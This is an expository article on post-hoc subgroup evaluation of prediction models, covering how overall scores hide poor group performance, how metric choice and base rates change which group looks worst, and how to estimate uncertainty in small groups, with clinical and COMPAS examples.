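# Which groups a prediction model predicts well or poorly, and why: post-hoc subgroup analysis of predictive performance

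## What a model's overall score hides

Post-hoc subgroup analysis of predictive performance means dividing the people in a finished prediction model's test data into groups and scoring the predictions for each group separately. Medical researchers call this subgroup analysis, while in machine learning it is usually called disaggregated evaluation. A prediction model is a rule that uses known facts about a person to estimate something unknown, such as whether a patient has tuberculosis or will come to an appointment. Developers usually fit the rule with a statistical or machine-learning method and then report its quality as a single number. That number is an average over everyone in the test data, so it can be good even when the predictions for some people are bad.

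For example, many clinics use software that estimates the probability that a patient will miss an appointment, so that staff can contact those most likely to be absent. In *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025) tested one such model on 92,457 adults with bookings at 12 community clinics in north Texas. The model was made by the records company Epic Systems and is used by more than 142 health care organisations. The outcome, or event to predict, was a missed appointment, not counting cancellations. Patients missed 23.0% of appointments. Features, which medical writers call predictors, are the facts a model receives beforehand; age and a history of missed appointments are typical.

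A model learns the link between features and outcome from training data, which are past cases whose outcome is already on record. Held-out data are cases that the developers keep out of training and use only to score predictions. They are kept separate because a flexible model can pick up chance patterns in the training cases and then predict those cases better than new ones. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) insist in the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, that no person appear in both the training and held-out data. Epic built its model before Agovi and colleagues tested it, so their patients served only as held-out data.

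Across all patients, the ratio of predicted to actual no-shows was 0.99, close to the ideal of 1. But the model predicted too few no-shows among non-Hispanic Black patients (a ratio of 0.86) and far too many in a mixed category of smaller racial groups (1.27), and these errors nearly cancelled out in the total. In every group, the model ranked patients by risk only slightly better than chance.

### How group scores combine

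An error rate hides a group in a different way. No group can have a negative error rate, so nothing cancels, but a large group can outweigh a small one. Let the loss of a prediction be a number for how bad it is, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Split n people into groups that do not overlap and that together include everyone. If group g holds n_g of them, its share is p_g = n_g / n, and its average loss L_g is the sum of its members' losses divided by n_g. Multiplying L_g by p_g gives that same sum divided by n, and adding up over the groups gives the overall average loss:

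L = Σ p_g L_g

If each case belongs to exactly one subgroup, a model's overall score is exactly the average of its subgroup scores, weighted by subgroup size, for every metric that is a mean over individual cases. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) call such metrics decomposable in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. This relationship does not hold for scores that compare cases with one another.

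Suppose a model has a 5% error rate on a group of 900 people and a 25% error rate on a group of 100. It makes 45 mistakes in the large group and 25 in the small one, so its overall error rate is 7%. The small group has a tenth of the people but more than a third of the mistakes. A reader who sees only the overall rate cannot distinguish this model from one with a 7% error rate in each group.

Because no loss is negative, p_g L_g can't exceed L, so L_g is at most L / p_g. With an overall error of 7%, the large group's error can be at most 7.8%, while the small group's can be anywhere from zero to 70%. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, apply this bound to radiology software. In the studies they collected on one chest X-ray product, sensitivity (the share of sick patients whom the software flags) averaged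 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients. Sensitivity among women could then be as low as 66%. For a group with 14% of the patients, it could be zero. These are the lowest values the arithmetic permits, not estimates. Strictly, the calculation should use the group's share of the sick patients rather than of all patients.

The weights p_g depend on who is in the test data. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) note in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that women with darker skin made up only 4.4% of Adience, a collection of photographs for testing software that guesses age and gender. A classifier could be wrong about every one of them and still score 95.6%. The weights also affect the choice between models. Replacing the model with the 7% error by one that errs on 4% of the large group and 33% of the small one lowers the overall error to 6.9%.

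In their reporting guideline, Collins and colleagues ask for a model's performance in key subgroups, with confidence intervals. Few studies of commercial products have reported this. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 validation studies of radiology AI and found that 77 gave both the sizes of the demographic groups and the performance in them. They found no evidence that newer studies do so more often. Their search ended in November 2024, seven months after the guideline appeared, so we cannot tell from their count whether the guideline has helped.

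### Which groups to compare

The identity holds for any division of people, so the analyst has to choose which groups to examine. Most evaluations split by one attribute at a time, often race, sex or age band. The usual reason, according to Barocas and colleagues, is that poor performance for people already at a disadvantage may compound existing injustice. They distinguish social categories such as race and gender from observable properties such as skin tone, hairstyle or glasses, and the choice between them affects what an analyst can find. Suppose that face-recognition software does badly with a hairstyle that mostly women wear. Splitting the results by gender would show that women get more of the errors but not that the hairstyle is the cause, while splitting them by hairstyle would identify the cause but not show that it mostly affects women.

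A performance gap between groups defined by one attribute can also be due to another attribute. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, describe a model that performs poorly for elderly patients. If a larger share of the women than of the men are elderly, the model will appear to fail women when results are split by sex, although the cause is age. The recorded attributes may also miss the groups that a model predicts poorly. When Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, split a chest X-ray classifier's test images by recorded attributes, accuracy was at least 0.80 in every group, but it was 0.61 in one of the groups formed by a clustering algorithm.

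Categories can also be too coarse. The Texas category with the ratio of 1.27 contains American Indian, Asian and Native Hawaiian patients, people of more than one of these races, and people who gave no race or ethnicity. Its score is another weighted average, so we can't tell from it which of these patients the model misjudges.

An intersection is a group defined by two or more attributes, such as women over 75. Analyzing one attribute at a time can completely miss a model's failure on such a group. Barocas and colleagues cite the Gender Shades study, in which three commercial programs that classify faces by gender all had higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women overall or darker-skinned people overall. In one task in *Intersectional Divergence* (2025), the gap in error by race looked small for both sexes combined but was 48.6% among men and 3.3% among women. A neural network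 in *Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026), a case study of government data, appeared fair to the category "Africa" as a whole but clearly unfair to the Muslims within it.

Scores for intersections of groups, such as Black women, need careful interpretation, however. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) reports how well a model predicted deaths in intensive care, using a score on which 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.61 for all patients, 0.57 for women, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. Part of the drop may come from the metric, because this score tends to fall when the event is rarer, and 9% of the Black patients died, compared with 13% of all patients. Intersections also contain fewer people. Two sexes, five age bands and ten regions make 100 combinations, so a test set of 10,000 people has an average of 100 in each, with far fewer in some.

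People with incomplete records are easy to overlook because no column in the data identifies them as a group. Roller and colleagues also examined a model that sorts ambulance patients by urgency at a German emergency department. It recognised 86% of the most urgent cases overall, but only 67% among patients whose age was not recorded. Other models return no prediction when a required entry is missing, so a score averaged over the people who received predictions leaves these patients out. *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models* reports that the PREDICT v3 model could not estimate survival for about a quarter of the patients in one breast cancer cohort.

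The people left out are not a random sample either. *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* points out that severely ill patients tend to have full records because they see doctors often, while people with poor access to care have sparser ones. Barocas and colleagues describe the same problem in face identification, where a test that uses only photographs in which software has already detected a face will miss every detection failure.

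### Planned and post-hoc analysis

An analysis is planned if the analysts write down the groups, the metric and the comparison before they can see any results. Ideally, they also write down which way they expect the difference to go, as *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews* recommends for medical treatments. An analysis is post-hoc if somebody designs or runs it after building the model, when the model's results are available.

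Post-hoc findings can mislead because the analyst picks out groups after seeing their scores. Among forty groups, one will score worst even if the model works equally well for all of them, and that score will tend to exaggerate how poorly the model works for that group. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, imagine a researcher who hopes to show that survey answers predict depression in teenagers and tries different outcome questions and school grades until some combination gives a good score.

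Drug regulators face a similar problem with post-hoc subgroup analyses. *Methodological Insights on Biomarker‐Based Patient Selection* describes a company that expected its drug to benefit patients with high values of a biomarker most. The trial failed, and the company then presented post-hoc analyses in which high values went with less benefit. The European Medicines Agency's committee accepted these only as a source of hypotheses. The parallel with prediction is loose, because nobody can directly observe a treatment's effect in a single patient, whereas every held-out case has a prediction and a recorded outcome. We can therefore calculate a group's error rate on those cases directly, but it is uncertain whether the same gap between groups would appear among new people.

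Barocas and colleagues also distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a stated hypothesis and must account for everything else that affects performance, from exploratory ones, which need not be conclusive. They judge that most well-known disaggregated evaluations are exploratory. Exploratory work is still useful because developers cannot list in advance all the ways a model will fail, and a surprising gap gives them a hypothesis, which they must then test on new cases. Looking at held-out results group by group does not bias the model's overall score. But if developers then change the model and score it again on the same people, they have partly fitted it to the test data, and Hofman and colleagues warn that the new score is no longer an unbiased estimate.

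### Where a model fails, and why

Finding where a model fails means comparing its loss across groups and checking whether any gap would recur in new data. A gap alone doesn't show why the model fails, because even the best possible model can score differently in different groups. Pfohl and colleagues show that such differences are expected when groups differ in their features or in how outcomes depend on those features. A group may be predicted poorly because its outcomes are hard to predict from the available data, or because a particular method predicts them less well than another could.

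The simplest explanation for a gap between groups is chance, since a few unlucky cases can move a small group's score a long way. If the gap is real, the features may be missing or poor for the group with the worse score. Petersen and colleagues mention that breast tissue obscures part of the chest in X-rays of women. Roller and colleagues suspect that a kidney-transplant model does worse in older patients because a standard measure of kidney function is less reliable in frail people with little muscle. No method can recover information that the data lack, so statisticians call the resulting error irreducible.

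A shortage of training cases often only partly explains why a model predicts poorly for a group, although it is usually the first explanation offered. Petersen and colleagues discuss a study of chest X-ray classifiers in which a model trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for some diseases. In the intensive-care data of Roller and colleagues, performance scores were lower for Black patients, who made up 9% of the cases, than for Asian patients (2%) or Hispanic patients (3%), although scores for groups that small are unreliable.

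Errors in the recorded outcomes affect both the model, which is trained on them, and its score, which is measured against them. A manual check of the German ambulance data found that about 30% of the urgency labels were false. Such errors can be more common in some groups than in others. For example, a patient who is never tested has no positive result on file. In the simulations in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), performance gaps appeared when doctors tested one group less than another at equal risk, but only if the groups also differed in their patterns of risk. Barocas and colleagues say that when nobody can establish the extent or nature of the mislabelling, even a carefully designed comparison of groups is meaningless.

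The method may be unsuitable. If the outcome depends on the features differently in a minority than in the majority, a simple model fitted to everyone will mostly follow the majority's pattern. A more flexible method, or a separate model for the minority, might do better with the same data. One way to check is to run several methods and compare their errors in the group. If one method does badly and others do not, the method is probably at fault rather than the features. If all of them do badly, the features could be poor, but the cause could also be too few cases or faulty records.

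## How the choice of metric changes which group looks worst

The same predictions can make one group look worst on one metric and a different group look worst on another. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe such a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants as high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated a larger share of white defendants as low risk. The program's developers replied that a high rating meant much the same for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants with that rating reoffended. Both sets of figures were correct, but the two sides were using different metrics.

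### Definitions

A model that predicts a yes-or-no event usually gives each person a predicted risk, q, between 0 and 1. Let y be 1 if the person has the event and 0 if not. The squared error of the prediction is (q − y)², so a predicted risk of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A group's Brier score is its average squared error, and lower is better. For numerical outcomes such as income, analysts also average the squared difference between predicted and actual values.

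R-squared (R²) compares the model with a benchmark that gives everyone the average outcome:

R² = 1 − (model's average squared error) / (benchmark's average squared error)

The base rate p is the share of a group in which the event happens. For a yes-or-no event, the benchmark's Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a base rate of 50% and 0.09 at 10%. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than the benchmark, and a negative value means they are worse. Medical papers often call this R² the scaled Brier score.

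AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who has the event than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't, with a tie counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance. Medical writers also call it the c-statistic and say that it measures discrimination. The predicted risks affect it only through their order.

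A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of people given a 20% risk have the event. Analysts usually check calibration by sorting people into bins by predicted risk and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the share who had the event.

The remaining metrics need a threshold, and the model flags anyone whose predicted risk reaches it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues illustrate these metrics in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, which doctors often use when choosing the type of surgery, ADNEX flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 of the benign ones.

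| Metric | Definition | ADNEX at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all people whom the model classifies correctly | 79% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | share of people with the event whom the model flags | 414 / 434 = 95% |
| False positive rate | share of people without the event whom the model flags | 164 / 460 = 36% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | share of flagged people who have the event | 414 / 578 = 72% |
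| F1 | 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) | 0.82 |

ProPublica compared false positive rates, along with the share of reoffenders whom COMPAS missed, which is 1 minus sensitivity. The developers compared precision.

### Correct predictions can score badly

A person's true risk is the share of people with the same features who have the event. Suppose that in group A half the people have a true risk of 0.1 and half have 0.9, while in group B half have 0.4 and half have 0.6. Both groups then have a base rate of 50%. Suppose also that the model predicts each person's true risk exactly.

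For a person in group A with a risk of 0.1, the squared error is 0.01 if no event occurs (a 90% chance) and 0.81 if the event occurs (a 10% chance), so the average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. By symmetry, the average is also 0.09 for people with a risk of 0.9, so A's Brier score is 0.09. For a person in group B with a risk of 0.4, the average is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The other half of the group has the same average, so B's Brier score is 0.24. The benchmark's Brier score is 0.25 in both groups, which makes R² 0.64 in A and 0.04 in B.

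In A, the high-risk half contains 90% of the people who have the event and 10% of those who don't. If we draw one person with the event and one without, the chance that the first is high-risk and the second is low-risk is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The chance that both come from the same half is 0.18, and because these ties count half, they add 0.09. The AUC in A is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. The same calculation in B gives 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60.

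| Metric | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| R² | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy, sensitivity, precision and F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | perfect | perfect |

Group B looks far worse on every metric except calibration, even though the model's risk estimates are correct for everyone and no other model could do better with the same features. So a performance gap doesn't necessarily mean that any prediction is wrong.

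Even in this simple case, changing the threshold can change which group looks worse. At a threshold of 0.3, the model flags everyone in B, so B's sensitivity rises to 100% while A's stays at 90%. At a threshold of 0.7, it flags nobody in B, so B's sensitivity is zero.

### The spread of risk

A and B differ only in how far their members' risks lie from the group average. If a person's predicted risk r is correct, the expected squared error is r(1 − r). Averaging this over a group gives

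Brier score = p(1 − p) − V and R² = V / [p(1 − p)]

where V is the variance of the risks, that is, their average squared distance from p. It is 0.16 in A and 0.01 in B. The result holds for other metrics too: Pfohl and colleagues show that if a model gives everyone the correct risk for their group, differences in the distribution of those risks explain any difference in the groups' scores.

The spread of risks within a group can have a large effect on AUC and R². In simulations of 100,000 people with exactly correct risks, van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, obtained an AUC of 0.67 when the risks followed a bell curve, 0.83 when they were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and 0.93 when most lay near the two ends. The corresponding R² values were 0.08, 0.33 and 0.61. Researchers would often call the lowest of these AUCs poor or moderate and the highest excellent.

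Van Dalen concludes from this that if heart-disease risk follows such a bell curve, a tool with an AUC above 0.67 must be inaccurate, so the population would set a ceiling on AUC. But that ceiling holds only while the features stay the same. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the base rate fixes a group's average risk, while the features determine how the risks spread around it. A new blood test might divide people who all had a risk of 50% into some with 10% and others with 90%. The AUC would rise, and the new risks would be as correct as the old one. Group B is therefore hard to predict from the features in use, but may be easier to predict from others.

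*Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* relates AUC to the spread of a single feature. Suppose the feature follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ among people with and without the event, and each extra unit of it adds β to the log-odds of the event (the logarithm of p / (1 − p)). Then

AUC = Φ(σβ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each year of age adds 0.08 to the log-odds, the AUC is 0.71 in a group whose ages have a standard deviation of 10 years and 0.61 in one where it is 5 years, although age has the same effect in both. This matters for anyone who splits results by age band. People within a band are of similar age, so a model that relies heavily on age will usually have a lower AUC in the bands than in the whole population.

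Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets*, found similar variation when they examined QRISK2, a model of ten-year cardiovascular risk, in 364 general practices. Its average AUC was 0.83, but they estimated that its AUC in a new practice could plausibly be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.88. They name differences in the mix of patients as a major reason models perform differently in different places, even where each feature has the same effect.

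### The base rate

Suppose only 10% of people in a group C have the event. In this group, 18% of people have a risk of 0.5 and the rest about 0.012, and the model again gets every risk right. At a threshold of 0.5, C matches A on AUC, accuracy and sensitivity, all 0.90. C has a better Brier score than A (0.055 against 0.09) but worse R² (0.39 against 0.64), precision (0.50 against 0.90) and F1 (0.64 against 0.90). Depending on the metric, an analyst could report that the model works better for C, worse for C or equally well for both.

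The Brier score is low in C partly because p(1 − p) is small when events are rare. Accuracy is also easy to achieve, since classing everyone in C as event-free would be right 90% of the time. Precision moves the other way. If S is the sensitivity and F the false positive rate, then

precision = S·p / [S·p + F·(1 − p)]

so when the event is rarer, false alarms make up more of the flags.

The German emergency-department model tested by Roller and colleagues is a real example. For the most urgent patients, sensitivity was 87% among men and 85% among women, but precision was 27% for men and 16% for women, and F1 was 0.41 for men and 0.26 for women. Only 0.99% of the women were in this class, compared with 1.77% of the men. If the test patients had these base rates, the formula implies false positive rates of about 4.2% for men and 4.5% for women. With the men's base rate, precision among women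 would have been about 26%, so the women's lower base rate accounts for nearly all of the gap in precision. Staff still need to know about the low precision, because a woman flagged by the model is less likely than a flagged man to be an urgent case. But comparing F1 between groups requires some adjustment for the base rate, as in analyses of PreFer, a Dutch challenge to predict who would have a child.

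The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all levels of sensitivity, also depends on the base rate. Pandey, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting first-episode homelessness among US Veterans using longitudinal EHR data*, report that near-term homelessness was harder to predict than homelessness over a longer period. One of their models had an AUPRC of 2.2% for the next three months and 6.7% for the next twelve. But only 0.32% of veterans became homeless within three months, compared with 1.19% within twelve. The AUPRC was therefore about seven times the base rate for the shorter period and less than six times for the longer one. The model's AUC was also slightly higher for the shorter period (0.797 against 0.781). The same problem affects their age comparison, in which another model had an AUPRC of 8.9% for veterans under 30 and 1.8% for those aged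 80 or over. A reader would need the rate of homelessness in each age band to know how much of that gap comes from differences in how well the model predicts.

Many researchers still prefer AUPRC for rare events. Pandey and colleagues argue that it is more sensitive than AUC to precision among the people at highest risk, which is a reasonable concern for a program that can help only a few. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) accept that AUPRC suits some uses but show that choosing models by it can harm groups with low base rates. They simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly made small random changes to the ranking. When they kept the changes that most improved overall AUPRC, AUC rose in the 5% group and fell in the 1% group. When they selected by overall AUC, it rose in both. On real data, their results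 were mixed where base rates were similar and closer to the predicted harm from AUPRC where base rates differed more. The choice of metric can therefore help create a gap between groups during development, as well as affect how large the gap looks afterwards.

Sensitivity and the false positive rate often vary with the base rate, although their formulas do not include it. In a group whose risks are generally higher, more people lie above any fixed threshold, including people who will not have the event. In the Florida data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offence. Arrests are an imperfect measure of offending, and the error may differ by race. Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted their own model to these data. The false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants, yet AUC was 0.76 for them and 0.75 for white defendants. They then deliberately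 worsened the predictions for Black defendants by pooling low-risk and high-risk people and assigning them all their average risk. The false positive rate fell, but it matched the rate for white defendants only when AUC had dropped to 0.57. They also cite a proof that when base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot have both equal error rates and equal predictive values across groups, so no adjustment of COMPAS could have satisfied both ProPublica and the developers.

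### Pooled scores and scores within groups

Differences between groups can also make a model look good overall when it cannot tell the members of any group apart. Suppose two groups of 100 people have base rates of 0.2 and 0.8, and a model predicts the group's base rate for every member. The predictions within each group are identical, so AUC is 0.5 and R² is 0 in both groups. For all 200 people together, AUC is 0.80 and R² is 0.36.

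The 0.80 comes from pairing each of the 100 people who had the event with each of the 100 who did not, which makes 10,000 pairs. In 6,400 pairs, the person with the event is in the high-rate group and the other person is in the low-rate group, so the model ranks them correctly. In 400 pairs the groups are reversed, so the model ranks them wrongly. The remaining 3,200 pairs are ties, which count as half correct, because both people are in the same group. The model therefore ranks people correctly only when they come from different groups.

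R² changes for a different reason, which is that its benchmark changes. The Brier score is an average over individuals, so because it is 0.16 in each group, it is also 0.16 overall. But the benchmark for the pooled data predicts 0.5 for everyone and has a Brier score of 0.25, while each group's own benchmark has a Brier score of 0.16. Anyone who reports R² for a group should therefore state whether the benchmark uses the group's average or the pooled average.

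A pooled AUC can also be lower than the AUC in every group. Suppose that in one group a model predicts a risk of 0.1 for people without the event and 0.3 for people with it, and in another group it predicts 0.5 and 0.7. The AUC is 1 in each group. But the model ranks people with the event in the first group below people without it in the second, so if all four sets of people are the same size, the pooled AUC is 0.75.

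### Groups defined by the outcome

Grouping people by their outcome produces gaps in error even when the predictions are as good as they can be. Suppose everyone has a 15% risk and gets a prediction of 0.15. The squared error is 0.85² = 0.7225 for people who go on to have the event and 0.15² = 0.0225 for the rest. The first error is 32 times as large as the second, although nothing distinguished the two groups beforehand and nobody was intrinsically harder to predict. Raising every prediction to 0.5 would cut the error for people with the event to 0.25, but it would nearly double the overall Brier score, from 0.1275 to 0.25.

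*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that scoring forecasts only on the largest outcomes can favour a plainly bad forecaster. In its simulation, each outcome is the sum of a part that forecasters can know and random noise. One forecaster reports the known part, which is the best possible forecast, and another always adds 2.5 to it. Their average squared errors are 0.67 and 6.96 over all cases, but 2.12 and 1.61 among the largest 5% of outcomes. The second forecaster does better there because very large outcomes tend to be cases in which the noise was positive, so the best possible forecast is usually too low for them.

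The remedy is to group cases by something known in advance. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping by the forecast itself, as does *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), which uses the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday. To judge its forecasts, the shop should compare average sales with the prediction across all days with similar predicted sales, not only the days when it ran out. Error maps from the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition to predict outcomes for American families, have the same problem where they sort families by outcome.

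Sensitivity is measured only in people who have the event, but it is still useful when the harm falls on them. For example, a hospital may need to know whether a screening program misses a larger share of cancers in women than in men. This comparison is legitimate because the groups are known beforehand. Sensitivity should be reported with the false positive rate, because a model that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 100%. Lower sensitivity in one group also doesn't show that its predicted risks are less accurate. In the group where everyone has a 15% risk, sensitivity is 100% at a threshold of 10% and zero at a threshold of 20%, even if the model predicts that risk correctly.

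### Which metric to use

The right metric depends on what the analyst wants to know about the group. The last column of the table lists what can produce a gap between groups even when every predicted risk is correct.

| Question | Metric | Other causes of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| How far are the predictions from what happened? | Squared error or Brier score | base rate, spread of risk |
| How much better are they than the group's average? | R² | spread of risk, base rate |
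| Do people with the event get higher risks than people without it? | AUC | spread of risk |
| Do predicted risks match observed frequencies? | Calibration | none, apart from chance |
| How often is the classification right? | Accuracy | base rate, spread of risk, threshold |
| What share of events does the model catch, and with how many false alarms? | Sensitivity and false positive rate | distribution of risk, threshold |
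| How likely is a flagged person to have the event? | Precision | base rate, spread of risk, threshold |

F1 combines precision and sensitivity without an explicit weight for missed cases relative to false alarms, and Van Calster and colleagues advise against it in medicine. For decisions, they prefer net benefit, which is the share of people who are true positives minus a weighted share who are false positives. The weight is t / (1 − t) at a threshold of t, so at 10% nine unnecessary operations count as much as one necessary one. ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.44 at that threshold, compared with 0.43 if surgeons gave every woman the more extensive operation. Because a group's net benefit cannot exceed its base rate, comparing the model with the alternatives within each group is better than comparing net benefit between groups.

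Analysts should report calibration beside AUC for each group. Riley and colleagues cite a review of 78 validation studies in which 68% did not report calibration. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would make the risks useless but leave AUC unchanged. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in a population with 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. In the Florida data, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60% of the time. COMPAS could rank women well among themselves and still overstate their risk.

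Equal AUCs can also hide a problem. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes a case in which the features had weaker effects in the new patients, which lowers AUC, but the patients were also more varied, which raises it. A test based on AUC alone found no difference. The method in *Model-Based ROC Curve* can separate the two effects. It calculates the AUC a group would have if its predicted risks were correct and compares it with the actual AUC. If a model gave the two halves of group B risks of 0.1 and 0.9, the expected AUC would be 0.90 and the actual AUC would still be 0.60.

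Good calibration is not sufficient either. If a model gave everyone in group A a risk of 0.5, its calibration would be perfect, but its AUC would be 0.5 even though the features could support an AUC of 0.90. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how a bank could discriminate this way by basing risks only on an applicant's neighbourhood and ignoring income and credit history. The risks could be well calibrated for every racial group while the bank turned down creditworthy people in poor areas. When a group has good calibration and a low AUC, its outcomes may therefore be hard to predict from the available features, or the model may not be using the information in them.

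## Estimating a group's score from few people

A group's score on held-out data is an estimate, because a different sample of people from the same group would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error (SE) measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to the next. For a share θ, such as an error rate or a sensitivity, calculated from n independent cases, it is

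SE = √[θ(1 − θ) / n]

An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If analysts drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the group's true score.

Suppose 40 people in a group have the event and a model flags 32 of them. Its sensitivity is 0.80 with a standard error of 0.063, so the 95% confidence interval is 0.68 to 0.92. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many people with the event.

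The n in the formula counts only the cases that the metric uses. For sensitivity, these are the people who have the event, so at a base rate of 10% a group needs about 400 people to include 40 of them. A fairly large group can therefore still have a very uncertain sensitivity. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), which splits the results of a model of hospital deaths by ethnicity, gender and insurance, includes a group with at least 100 patients but only five deaths.

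Groups quickly become small when they are defined by several attributes at once. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a test set of 5,000 American hospital patients with diabetes. Of these patients, 2,689 are women, 620 of the women are over 80, and six of those 620 are Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of sex, age band and race, eight have fewer than ten patients.

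The usual interval fails in groups this small. If a model catches all five events in a group, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the sensitivity were certainly 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small tests with known true scores and found these intervals too narrow. Even with 100 cases, the nominal 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which contains every true score that is reasonably compatible with the result. For five events out of five, the Wilson interval runs from 57% to 100%.

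### Gaps between two groups

When two groups contain different, unrelated people, the standard error of the gap between their scores is

SE of gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Analysts usually call a gap statistically significant if its 95% interval excludes zero. Power is the probability that a study will find a significant gap when a true gap of a given size exists. For 80% power, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [θ₁(1 − θ₁) + θ₂(1 − θ₂)] / (θ₁ − θ₂)²

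cases. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 0.80 from one of 0.70 therefore takes 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 people with the event in each group. At a base rate of 10%, that means 2,900 people per group. Distinguishing 0.80 from 0.75 takes about 1,090 people with the event in each.

With only 40 such people per group, the power to detect the gap between 0.80 and 0.70 is about 18%. To be significant, the observed gap would have to be at least about 0.19, nearly twice the true gap. So a significant gap in a small study is probably an overestimate.

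Some metrics, such as AUC and R², have no simple formula for the standard error. The bootstrap works for almost any metric, by treating the test data as a stand-in for the population and drawing new samples from them. For a gap between two groups, it has four steps:

1. From the n₁ people in the first group, draw n₁ people at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep each person's prediction and outcome together. Do the same in the second group.
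2. Calculate the metric in each new sample and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Sort the resulting gaps and take the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% as the ends of the 95% interval.

The model stays fixed, so the interval accounts for uncertainty from which people are in the test sample, but not for how the model would have changed with different training data.

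The bootstrap can't make up for a shortage of people, because it only reuses the cases it has. Herlihy and colleagues found that bootstrapping each small group separately gave intervals that missed the true score too often. Intervals worked much better when calculated from a variance estimated on everyone and divided by each group's size, which assumes that individual cases vary equally in all groups. A small resample may also contain nobody with the event, which leaves AUC undefined. The *meval* software (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) avoids this by resampling people with and without the event separately.

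### Linked cases

These methods assume that cases are independent. But members of a household share an address and an income, and several scans of one patient show the same heart, so the model's errors on them tend to be alike. Treating such cases as independent makes the intervals too narrow. To avoid this, the analyst can resample whole households or patients, keeping all of each one's cases together. If a household can have members in both groups, as when comparing men with women, the analyst should resample households from the entire test set and then split each resample into groups.

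Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test for language models in which many questions concern the same passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

Herlihy and colleagues show that treating recordings from the same speaker as independent can change a conclusion about groups. They reanalysed the word error rates of five commercial speech-recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender had a combined effect beyond their separate ones. When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, the separate effects remained, but the evidence for a combined effect disappeared.

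### Two models on the same people

Comparing two models is easier than comparing two groups, because both models can make predictions for the same people. Suppose model A is wrong about 60 of the 200 people in a group and model B is wrong about 46. Both are wrong about 40 of these people. The error rates are 0.30 and 0.23. If each model had its own sample of 200 people, the 0.07 difference would have a standard error of 0.044 and an interval from −0.02 to 0.16.

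A paired analysis starts from the difference for each person: 1 if only A is wrong (20 people), −1 if only B is wrong (six people), and 0 for everyone else. The average is still 0.07, but the standard error of these differences is 0.025 and the interval is 0.02 to 0.12. Miller gives the general relation,

SE of paired difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ·SE_A·SE_B)

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors, here 0.68. Pairing helps because some people are hard for both models, and subtracting removes this shared difficulty.

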